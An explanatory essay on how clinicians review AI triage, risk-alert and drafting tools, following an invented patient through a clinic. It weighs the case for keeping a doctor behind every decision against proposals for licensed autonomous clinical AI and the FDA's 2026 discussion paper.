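# Human review of clinical AI: how triage, prioritisation and drafting tools change the doctor's role

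## What the tools do and what it means for a doctor to review them

Human review of clinical AI means that a doctor or other clinician checks what software has produced about a patient. Sorting tools (triage or prioritisation tools) set the order in which staff see patients, scans or messages. Risk alerts warn that a patient may have, or may soon develop, a dangerous condition. Drafting tools write a reply, note, letter or summary for a clinician to edit and approve. An ambient scribe, for example, is a drafting tool that listens to a consultation and writes the visit note. Sorting tools and risk alerts mostly use predictive models, which estimate the chance of some event from data on earlier patients. Hospitals have had versions of these tools for decades. Drafting tools are newer and run on large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce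 text in response to a request.

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinician in the loop*. What that review involves depends a good deal on the tool, which is easier to see by following one patient through a clinic.

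### One patient, six tools

Anna is an invented patient. She is 61, smoked until her forties and has had a cough for seven weeks. She messages her clinic through its patient portal, the secure website where patients contact staff and see results. She mostly asks for something to help her sleep, but near the end of the message she mentions a little blood in a tissue.

A nurse or doctor used to open such messages roughly in the order they arrived and pull out the worrying ones. Now software scores each message for urgency and sorts the inbox by score. The doctor can check the score by reading the message. But if the software has classed Anna's message as a question about sleep, it sits low in the inbox, and the doctor may not open it until the next day, when it is too late for the check to prevent the delay.

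A language model condenses Anna's old letters, test results and scan reports into half a page, which the doctor reads before the visit instead of skimming the originals. The doctor can question a false statement in the summary, such as that Anna never smoked, but can't see what the summary leaves out. If it omits a six-year-old report of a small spot on her lung, the doctor will find out only by going through the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

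Doctors used to type the visit note while the patient talked, or in the evening. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly two hours of documentation for every hour of direct clinical time. With an ambient scribe, Anna gives consent, the system records the conversation, and a language model turns the recording into a formatted note for the doctor to review, edit and sign. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes this sequence in its account of the Cleveland Clinic's roll-out. The draft may leave something out, put a remark in the wrong context or add incorrect content, and *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* calls for more research on these kinds of error. For example, if Anna brings her daughter, who mentions her own asthma, the scribe could write the asthma into Anna's history.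 In the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care*, British general practitioners (GPs) who use scribes reported errors most often in consultations with several people talking. The doctor can check the draft against their own memory of the conversation, provided they read it soon.

The doctor orders a chest X-ray. Radiologists, the specialists who interpret scans, used to read films in order of arrival, except those the ordering doctor had marked urgent. Now an image model processes each film first. The most widely used type, a convolutional neural network, passes small filters over the picture to pick up edges, shapes and textures, as Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical AI in Radiology*. These detection models can draw a box round a suspicious area. The software then moves suspicious films up the reading list, and Anna's goes from sixtieth to fourth. In systems that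 put suspicious cases first, the final decision stays with a human, according to *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability*. That is true of the diagnosis, because the radiologist still reads Anna's film and can disagree about the shadow. But nobody approves the new order, and the films moved down the list stay unread until their turn comes.

Meanwhile, another model calculates Anna's risk of lung cancer from her age, smoking history and past results. Her doctor would once have judged this risk from experience or with a printed scoring chart. Now the model produces a percentage, and an alert if it passes a threshold. The doctor has to ask whether the data behind the percentage are right (an out-of-date smoking entry could lower it), whether the model takes any account of the blood in the tissue, and whether the result justifies a further scan.

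Finally, Anna writes to ask about her result. Doctors used to write such replies from scratch or phone the patient. Now a drafting tool in the record system writes a reply for the doctor to edit and send. The doctor can check the wording fairly easily, but it is harder to notice that a polite and accurate message is the wrong response because Anna needs a phone call and an appointment this week.

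Sorting changes whom the doctor sees first, while drafting and summarising change what the doctor reads about that person. A doctor reviewing a bad draft has the mistake on the screen. When the sorting is wrong, the mistake concerns a patient who isn't on the screen, so taking more care with the person at the top of the list doesn't help the one at the bottom. Risk alerts have some of both problems, because the doctor can check an alert that fires but has nothing to check when one fails to fire.

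### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a sorting tool or risk alert is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. For example, software with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 91% might check 1,000 scans, of which 70 show disease. It would flag about 64 of the 70 diseased scans (92%) and wrongly flag about 84 of the 930 healthy ones (9%).

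| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 84 | 148 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 846 | 852 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only about 43% of the 148 flags are right, even though the software correctly classifies more than 90% of diseased scans and more than 90% of healthy ones. Healthy scans outnumber diseased ones by about 13 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. The share of correct flags falls as the disease gets rarer. If only 10 scans in 1,000 showed disease, the same software would flag about 98 and be right about 9 of them. To estimate how many flags will be right, a hospital therefore needs to know how common the disease is among its own patients, as well as the vendor's two percentages.

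Among the 148 flagged scans, the radiologist has to dismiss 84 false alarms without dismissing any of the 64 real cases. Among the other 852, the radiologist has to find six diseased scans that the software ranked as unremarkable. The radiologist will eventually reach all six, perhaps late, if the hospital uses the software only to reorder the list, but nobody would find them if the hospital stopped reading unflagged scans.

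### How widely hospitals and doctors use the tools

Anna's clinic is somewhat better equipped than most. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. They estimate that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI and that 77% used generative AI, the kind that writes text, up from 32% a year earlier. Hospitals that reported any of the 16 listed uses had about nine on average.

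Individual doctors report much less use of these tools than hospitals do. The American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' organisation, surveyed physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those surveyed, 1,342 answered the question about which tools they use in their practice. The table compares their answers with the hospital figures.

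| Use | Hospitals, from Richwine and colleagues | Doctors, from the AMA |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 73% (ambient scribes) | 28% (notes, charts or billing codes, by any tool) |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% | no comparable figure |
| Identifying high-risk outpatients | 59% | no comparable figure |
| Help with interpreting images | 55% | 17% (assistive diagnosis of any kind) |
| Portal messages | 42% | 19% (draft replies) |
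| Chart summaries | 33% (for nursing handover) | 28% (for any purpose) |

Much of the gap probably comes from counting hospitals rather than doctors, since a hospital can report using an AI scribe even if only some of its doctors use it. The hospital survey also does not separately cover tools that sort messages or reorder reading lists, so their use is harder to estimate.

The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, states that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. But that total includes 9% who were uncertain which tools their practice offered. The other 72% reported using at least one.

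Scribe adoption can also be checked without surveying users. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* uses records from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. It reports that 62.6% of hospitals on Epic's system belonged to health systems that had installed an ambient tool, or were installing one, by June 2025. Adoption was lower in Britain, where 14% of the 1,003 GPs in *Ambient AI in primary care* used a scribe in August 2025 and another 39% intended to adopt one soon.

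All of these figures may already be too low. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of US physicians in a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors that also offers AI tools, said they used AI daily. That count includes searches of the medical literature as well as use of the tools in Anna's clinic.

### In, on and out of the loop

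In human-in-the-loop review, a person checks and approves each output before it takes effect. In human-on-the-loop review, the AI acts without waiting for approval, while a person monitors it and can step in. In autonomous use, the doctor is out of the loop, and the output takes effect without a clinician checking that case.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that carry over to Anna. When her doctor edits a reply before sending it, the doctor is in the loop. If a conversational system phoned her to ask about the cough and a nurse later reviewed selected recordings, the nurse would be on the loop. The safety of that arrangement would depend on how likely the nurse was to catch an error while someone could still correct it. In the most automated version, the system makes routine calls at scale and passes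 on only the cases that meet criteria the hospital set beforehand. Staff handle those cases and watch for harm across all patients. Hospitals can also first run a tool silently, logging its outputs without showing them to anyone, to see how it performs on their own patients. Poursoltan and colleagues write that human-in-the-loop review may remain the right long-term choice for many uses, and they don't treat these arrangements as successive stages.

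A tool can belong to two of these categories at once. Anna's X-ray is in the loop for diagnosis, because a radiologist reads it before anyone acts on it. But the software changed its place in the queue without anyone's approval, and that reordering is autonomous unless somebody is watching the list.

### Being present, checking, signing off and being able to change the result

The phrase "a doctor reviews it" can mean four things. The doctor may only be present somewhere in the process. The doctor may check the output by comparing it with the record, the film or the patient. The doctor may sign off on the output, which means recording their approval and taking responsibility for it. Or the doctor may have the power to change the result, so that their disagreement alters what happens to the patient.

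Any of these can occur without the others. If Anna's doctor reaches her note at the end of a long evening and signs it unread, the doctor has been present and signed off but has not checked it. A nurse who spots the blood in Anna's message has checked it, but may be unable to move it up an inbox that only the software can reorder. It is hard to tell these cases apart from outside, because the signature looks the same whether or not anyone read the text. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that light edits are also ambiguous, since the model may have been accurate or the reviewer may not have looked hard enough. The reviewer may also have looked but deferred to the model because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

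Several recent works try to define what people need in order to act as a real check on an AI system. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, whose commentary Duke Health summarises in *Comment*, name four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* describes the last condition as being able to "alter, suspend, or reverse" the consequences of a decision. The EU's AI Act similarly requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the authority and technical means to adapt the system or switch it off, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities.

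*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that a hospital should specify who reviews, when, with what information, with what power to override, and how the reviewer records the review. Otherwise a checkpoint can satisfy the procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence much as it was. *Beyond Automation* similarly argues that a regulator should not assign responsibility just by putting a human signature at the end of the process. For Anna's doctor, these conditions mean a few minutes with the old scan reports, a button that moves a message up the inbox, and a manager who accepts that both take time away from other patients.

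People who write about clinical AI disagree about the doctor's role. One view is that AI may support clinical judgment but a qualified person must take responsibility for every decision. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* links this view to a broad consensus in medical informatics. Another view is that AI should act alone where it does better. Its supporters can point to the tests in *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), where AI alone outperformed people who had access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. Toro-Tobon and colleagues take a third view, that a doctor's sign-off is a weak safeguard and that developers should bear part of the burden it places on doctors.

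## The case for a doctor behind every decision

Many doctors' organisations want a doctor to take responsibility for every medical decision. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework released in August with the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), lists five lasting responsibilities of doctors, including clinical judgment and the stewardship of technology. Later that month the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, announced an ethics paper asking doctors to use AI in ways that preserve their own judgment. Internationally, the World Medical Association (WMA) also insists, in *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration* (2025), that AI must augment human judgment and not replace it.

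Some defences of this view depend on the weaknesses of current tools, so they get weaker as the tools improve. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the research literature, found thirteen papers that keep the clinician responsible, and notes that authors sometimes justify this by AI's present unreliability or opacity. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, similarly told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop".

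In a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School make a case for the doctor's role that would hold even if AI never misdiagnosed anyone. They grant that AI can already match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as making diagnoses from written cases and health records, and they expect it to keep improving. UVA Research News quotes the commentary at length in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

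### The argument

Put together from these sources, the argument has four premises:

1. Care is more than a series of correct answers, so two patients with the same diagnosis may rightly get different treatments.
2. The record leaves out facts that matter to the choice, and the doctor learns them from the patient.
3. Choosing a treatment means deciding which risks one particular person should run.
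4. Someone has to answer for that choice afterwards, and software can't.

Therefore a doctor must stand behind the decision.

Suppose Anna's X-ray leads to a scan and a biopsy, which show early lung cancer. Guidelines generally favour surgery for patients fit enough for it. Focused radiotherapy is easier to recover from, but doctors are less sure how well it works in such patients. Anna looks after her husband, who has dementia and isn't mentioned in her record. She might accept a somewhat higher chance of the cancer returning to avoid weeks of recovery. No test result can settle whether she should. Her doctor can advise her, and will have to explain that advice to her in person if the cancer comes back.

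Parsons and Rodman write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", and that someone must answer for doing so. They point out that trials and guidelines mostly reflect the patients researchers studied, while real patients may have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that no trial measured. They conclude that the doctor's lasting role is accountability, or "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". The AMA similarly expects patients to keep relying on doctors for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability". According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP's paper adds that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate their values over time or form a therapeutic alliance, the working trust between patient and clinician.

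### Does care go beyond correct answers?

This premise is easy to accept for Anna's treatment but harder for her X-ray. Whether the shadow is a tumour is a question of fact, and Parsons and Rodman are willing to let AI take on more questions of that kind. So the premise supports involving a doctor in deciding what to do next, but it doesn't show that a doctor has to confirm every finding. Detection does involve a value judgment, since somebody has to choose how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found. But a vendor or hospital usually makes that choice once, for all patients, when it sets the software's threshold.

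The premise also leaves open who should help Anna choose. If the right treatment depends on her goals, a language model can ask about those too. Owens reports that Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors, arguing for autonomous use in a *JAMA* article, include prescribing treatments and managing chronic disease among the tasks at which AI rivals or outperforms doctors. Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called an art. In that reply he answers the claim about diagnosis but doesn't say what a doctor would add to a treatment plan that a machine had discussed with the patient.

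### Does only the doctor learn what the record omits?

A clinician writing for Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research company, recalls cases where nothing on paper gave a reason to act but something felt wrong, and acting on that instinct changed the outcome. These cases show that a record can miss something important, but not how often a doctor's instinct is right. Working that out would require also counting the hunches that led to needless tests or to nothing.

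Some evidence also suggests that software can draw out missing facts. Medical Economics describes a test of AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, across 159 simulated patient exams. Physicians rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time on eliciting the patient's complaints and 85% of the time on taking a medical history, against 50% on both for the doctors it was compared with. But a simulated patient has only the facts written into the case, and little reason to hold them back. A real patient such as Anna might not mention her husband until her third visit, when the doctor asks why she keeps looking at the clock.

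In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter defends the doctor's role but agrees with Emanuel's group that AI will learn to build an accurate "problem representation", a short statement of what matters in a messy case. He bases his defence on what doctors contribute beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment, which he thinks patients will probably continue to value. He accepts that reasonable people can disagree about how much of medicine this contribution covers.

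The AMA and the ACP would reply that patients confide in people they trust. The ACP paper cites survey data in which nearly 60% of Americans worry that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians (epocrates, *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care*, 2026). This is a reason to take trust seriously, but it measures what people expect to happen to a relationship, not what they would tell a machine. Some people may find it easier to tell software about drinking or missed pills.

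### Does having a stake make for better decisions?

Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". That is plausible, but a different decision isn't always a better one. The doctor's stake is not the same as the patient's, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that Anna doesn't need, which doctors call defensive medicine. Parsons and Rodman also describe a clinician who expects to see the patient again and so considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. This fits Anna's own doctor much better than the radiologist, who may never meet her.

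Patients seem to want a person to be responsible. In the focus-group study *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient insisted that "there has to be a physician behind it". The doctors in that study agreed that responsibility stays with them, but objected that they have no control over how developers design the systems. In the British study *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a doctor who has to sign off on treatment similarly asked how far developers should share the blame when an AI gives bad advice.

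In a report for its joint project with the AMA, DiMe acknowledges that doctors remain responsible for decisions that AI has influenced, even though they can't always see how well a system performs or how it fails. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* applies the argument from accountability to therapists, but says that services, developers and regulators should share the responsibility where therapists are short of time or lack the authority to challenge an AI output.

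The AMA has responded by asking for more than a doctor's sign-off. It has adopted a policy of working towards standards for decision-support tools, so that doctors get information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust". In October it also published a framework on who should be responsible when clinical AI fails, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). These steps fit the argument, since a doctor can hardly be responsible for a decision they couldn't understand or change.

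### Does owning the outcome mean checking every output?

Much of ordinary medicine suggests that a doctor can be responsible for a decision without checking all the work behind it. When a doctor orders a blood count, a machine counts the cells, and the doctor acts on the number without recounting them. A senior doctor is responsible for a trainee's work but sees only some of the trainee's patients. In both cases the doctor is responsible for the decision to rely on the machine or the trainee, and for noticing when a result doesn't fit the patient.

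Parsons and Rodman hold that ownership is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. A doctor who signs a note unread fails this condition. The condition applies to the decision rather than to each output that feeds into it, so a doctor who thinks hard about Anna's treatment meets it even without rechecking the software that measured her tumour.

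It also limits how many decisions one doctor can own. Suppose a doctor receives 60 drafted replies a day. Approving them at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, but opening each record and thinking about the patient would take three hours if each reply needed three minutes. If the clinic sets aside only 20 minutes, the doctor can sign all 60 replies but has time to think through only six or seven. Accepting Parsons and Rodman's condition would mean giving the doctor more time, sending the doctor fewer drafts, or admitting that no doctor owns most of the replies.

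With sorting tools, there may be no doctor's decision to own. When the software moved Anna's film from sixtieth place to fourth, it pushed 56 other films down by one, and no doctor reasoned about any of those moves. Somebody could still own the rule, such as a head of radiology who chose the threshold, looks into late diagnoses and can switch the reordering off. The AMA leaves room for this when it asks doctors to help define "where human oversight remains essential". But the head of radiology would then be responsible for a policy, which is much less than having a doctor behind every decision.

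### A refill and a cancer plan

All four premises apply to Anna's cancer treatment. They apply less well to a 34-year-old woman's request for a refill of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she has taken for four years without trouble. A drafting tool writes a reply approving the refill. The request has something close to a right answer, her record holds most of the information needed to judge it, and her doctor weighed the main risks when first prescribing the drug. Someone still has to be accountable for the refill, but a doctor could do that by setting the rules for which refills are approved and reviewing a sample of them.

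Now suppose she is pregnant and hasn't told the clinic. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, so the routine reply is dangerous, and the reason is missing from the record. A doctor who checked the draft against the record would also miss the pregnancy, so this hidden complication is weaker evidence for having a doctor review every decision than it seems. Somebody would have to ask her, and software could send the same question to every patient for whom it matters and pass the uncertain cases to a doctor.

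The ACP's position could allow such an arrangement. In 2024 the ACP wanted AI limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making, ecancer reported. Its 2026 paper, in epocrates' summary, says that autonomous AI should be rare, make only low-risk and low-complexity decisions, and always allow a clinician to step in. A straightforward refill could plausibly qualify. The AMA writes that its aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and it wants doctors to help decide which work technology can safely support.

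Some within the AMA want a stricter rule. A resolution that the AMA (2026) received in March called for model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also called for the Federation of State Medical Boards to be barred from enabling independent licences for AI. The proposed declaration makes no exception for refills. The four premises do not easily justify a rule that broad, although a legislator might prefer it because it is simpler to enforce than one that separates routine from risky prescriptions.

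The American College of Physicians also treats deskilling, the loss of a clinician's own ability through relying on a tool, as an ethical problem, because patients suffer when an automated system errs and the doctor can no longer catch the mistake. This concern applies even to easy cases. The American Medical Association also wants to preserve the independent expertise that oversight requires. The risk of deskilling is a good reason to keep doctors in practice but a weaker reason to have them approve every draft, since they might keep more skill by handling some prescription refills unaided.

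### What evidence would weaken the view

A trial of treatment decisions would bear on Parsons and Rodman's argument much more than another test in which AI diagnoses better than doctors, because they have already granted that point. Researchers could have some patients plan their treatment with a doctor and others with an AI system, and ask them a year later whether the treatment suited their lives and whether they regretted it. If the AI group did as well, it would be harder to maintain that weighing risks for one person needs a doctor. It would also help to know how much real patients, as opposed to simulated ones, disclose to doctors and to AI systems.

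The claim that doctors choose better when they have a stake can also be tested. It loses much of its support if doctors who expect to see a patient again choose no better than doctors who don't.

Accountability is harder to test, because the claim that a person should answer to the patient is partly a moral one. Still, a hospital or developer might show that it could be accountable by telling an injured patient what went wrong, paying compensation and fixing the system. If patients found this acceptable, the premise that someone must answer for the outcome would still stand, but it would no longer follow that this must be a doctor. Parsons and Rodman could reply that a company doesn't reason about Anna's case or have to face her at the next appointment. That reply has some force for her cancer treatment but very little for a refill her doctor approved in 20 seconds.

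## The case for letting AI act without a doctor's review

If a doctor adds almost nothing to a refill approved in 20 seconds, a clinic might drop the approval to save time. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla give a stronger reason in their essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). They argue that doctors who check an AI's work will increasingly make the result worse.

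They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, and that when AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together. They add that AI's lead is growing, because models keep improving while doctors who rely on them may lose skill. They conclude that AI will probably be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and that hospitals and lawmakers should prepare now.

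Two of the four authors stand to profit if they are right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father Vinod, a venture capitalist, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI, as Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would welcome a rebuttal to every such article by someone with no conflict of interest. The authors' interests are a reason to look closely at which studies they rely on, though those interests don't make the argument wrong.

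### Five tasks and the evidence for them

The table gives one result cited for each task, as reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

| Task | AI | Doctors | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting medical information | 88% favourable ratings for reviewing symptoms (Google's AMIE) | 35% | 159 simulated exams |
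| Listing and ranking possible diagnoses | Right diagnosis first in 60% (OpenAI's o3) | 15.9% | 377 complex cases for the AI, 302 of them for the doctors |
| Choosing tests | Right about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost (Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator) | – | 56 difficult cases |
| Prescribing treatment that follows guidelines | Appropriate in 90% (AMIE) | 37% | 159 simulated exams |
| Managing chronic disease | Best insulin dose in a median of 15 days (a voice-based system) | More than 56 days | Real patients with type 2 diabetes |

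These differences are large, but some of the comparisons gave the AI an advantage. The doctors in Microsoft's test worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the fourfold gap probably overstates the AI's lead over a doctor in an ordinary clinic. The insulin trial is the only one of the five in which AI treated real patients, and its task was narrow. The system adjusted one drug and could use blood sugar readings to measure the results.

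The argument also excludes surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy, which still need human hands. According to epocrates, it makes an exception for radiology too, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. A radiologist would therefore still read Anna's X-ray for now, while AI might take her history, choose her tests and manage her blood pressure.

### How a check can add errors

Emanuel explained to Southwick how a doctor's review could do harm, using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who corrects it will sometimes be wrong, and as the AI gets better, there are fewer real mistakes for the doctor to find.

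Suppose software answers 10,000 refill requests and gets 9,990 right. A doctor who reviews them all can fix at most 10 errors. If the doctor fixes five of those but wrongly overrules one in 500 of the correct answers, the review removes five errors and adds about 20.

More generally, let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overrules. Review reduces the number of errors only if

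*c*(1 − *p*) > *wp*.

When the AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor who corrects half of its errors still makes the results less accurate overall if they overrule more than about 5.6% of its correct answers. When the AI is right 99.9% of the time, that limit falls to 0.05%, or one correct answer in 2,000.

The formula gives every error the same weight, even though some errors are worse than others. A doctor who stops one lethal dose and needlessly delays 20 harmless refills by a day has increased the number of errors but done more good than harm. Counting errors works best for tasks where a mistake in either direction does about the same harm.

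Experiments can test whether doctors overrule good advice this often. The authors cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that adding a human lowered performance when the AI was better than the human. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject found this aversion, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. The authors also point to chess, where programs playing alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and programs by 2017. But a chess program has complete information about the position, while medical software may lack information that Anna's doctor has about her.

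The argument depends heavily on the word "consistently" in the paper's second premise. The paper also cites recent studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, including at diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes) and in cases with atypical features. An AI could therefore be better than doctors on average but worse for a particular kind of patient. In that case the best arrangement might be AI alone for most patients and a doctor for the rest, provided software or staff can tell the two groups apart. That would still allow autonomous use in some workflows, but it wouldn't support the paper's broader claim that keeping humans in or on the loop is likely to worsen AI's performance.

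The premise that AI's lead is growing is easier to accept, because the models in these studies have since been replaced and were often tested without being tailored to the task. The same point is used to dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, since 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. This is reasonable for written cases, because newer models do better on them. But those results are weaker evidence of how a newer model would cope with a patient who leaves out the important information.

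### When the alternative is no doctor

Robert Wachter has argued that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI, while AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". He finds the *JAMA* essay too techno-optimistic. Yet *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), which he co-wrote with Emanuel and Alon Bergman, supports AI that makes care decisions "without per-case clinician review". These positions are compatible because AI can be useful in a town without a doctor even if it's no better than one.

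Bergman made this argument in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. He described a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors, where patients wait weeks or drive for hours to see one. AI could help the remaining doctors work faster, but Bergman says that having so few doctors limits the gain and that heavier caseloads may burn them out. He considers autonomous AI the only option that really expands capacity.

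That last claim is too strong. If a visit takes a doctor 20 minutes and reviewing an AI-run visit takes five, the same doctor could cover four times as many patients, and do so remotely. Review becomes the bottleneck only when demand exceeds that capacity, or when a proper review takes nearly as long as the visit. A clinic could also speed up the reviews, but the doctor would then be less likely to catch errors.

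The argument from scarcity also lowers the standard AI has to meet. A system worse than Anna's doctor might still be much better for her than waiting six weeks with blood in her tissue. But if regulators approve it on that basis, a clinic with plenty of doctors could install the same system because it is cheaper. Bergman's proposal partly guards against this by tying each licence to defined tasks in a particular setting.

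### Licensing the system instead of approving each case

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked whether it was time to license AI. They noted that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. A language model that can discuss almost any symptom doesn't fit that system well.

Under the plan that Bergman described to Penn LDI, an AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. Clinicians would then supervise it in a clinic and review its cases, much as they do for newly qualified doctors in residency. If it performed well enough over a set number of patients, it would receive a licence for certain tasks. For instance, it might take histories and recommend next steps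 but still need a clinician to prescribe. The licence would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout. The AI would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

Clinicians would check every case for a limited period, and the results would justify checking fewer later. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, place the boundary between the two where software may act without a person authorising that particular case. They apply it to each task separately, so one system could book a blood test without approval but still need it for a prescription. They also stress that greater autonomy is optional.

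The exams would probably screen out few systems, since an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the licensing exam in 2023. The supervised period matters more, and it would have to be long. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, reviewers would need to see about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error, and they would have to be good at spotting them. A developer can also replace the model behind a licensed system overnight, a change with no close equivalent in a human doctor's career.

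Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, whose certificates would bind the states. He advises states not to certify clinical competence themselves, though some model bills would have them do so. One is the *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers. The act would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider, licensed by the state.

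### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA cites the licensure framework in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

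The FDA would judge risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. In two of the agency's examples, cited in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

Developers would first put the finished product through standard tests of safety, clinical skill and reliability across different patients. Both missing an emergency and sending everyone to the emergency department would count as failures. Developers would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by running the product silently in a clinic or having actors play patients. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's suggestion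 that the standard might be "a median clinician in practice". After release, developers would repeat the tests, and independent clinicians would review samples of real conversations.

For tools that act autonomously, this testing and sampling would have to replace case-by-case review. Sampling can show how often a system makes common mistakes, but it rarely helps the patients affected by them. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 conversations a month and makes a serious error in ten of them. Clinicians who review a random 2% will read 200 conversations a month and come across a serious error about once every five months.

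The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, strongly favours this exchange and argues that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. However, patients will already have encountered those failures by the time monitoring catches them. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether tools that patients use directly carry more risk, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. If no doctor is involved, the patient may be the only person able to notice a mistake.

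The paper also covers tools that doctors supervise. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA would sometimes test the doctor and the AI as a team, so the agency has not endorsed the *JAMA* article's conclusion.

### Objections and replies

Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called the *JAMA* essay's claim "unproven" because none of its studies took place in real-world medicine. The insulin trial is an exception, but the objection holds for most of the evidence. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that results from simulated cases don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Anna mentioned the blood near the end of her message, but a written case would put it in the first line because the writer would already know that it mattered.

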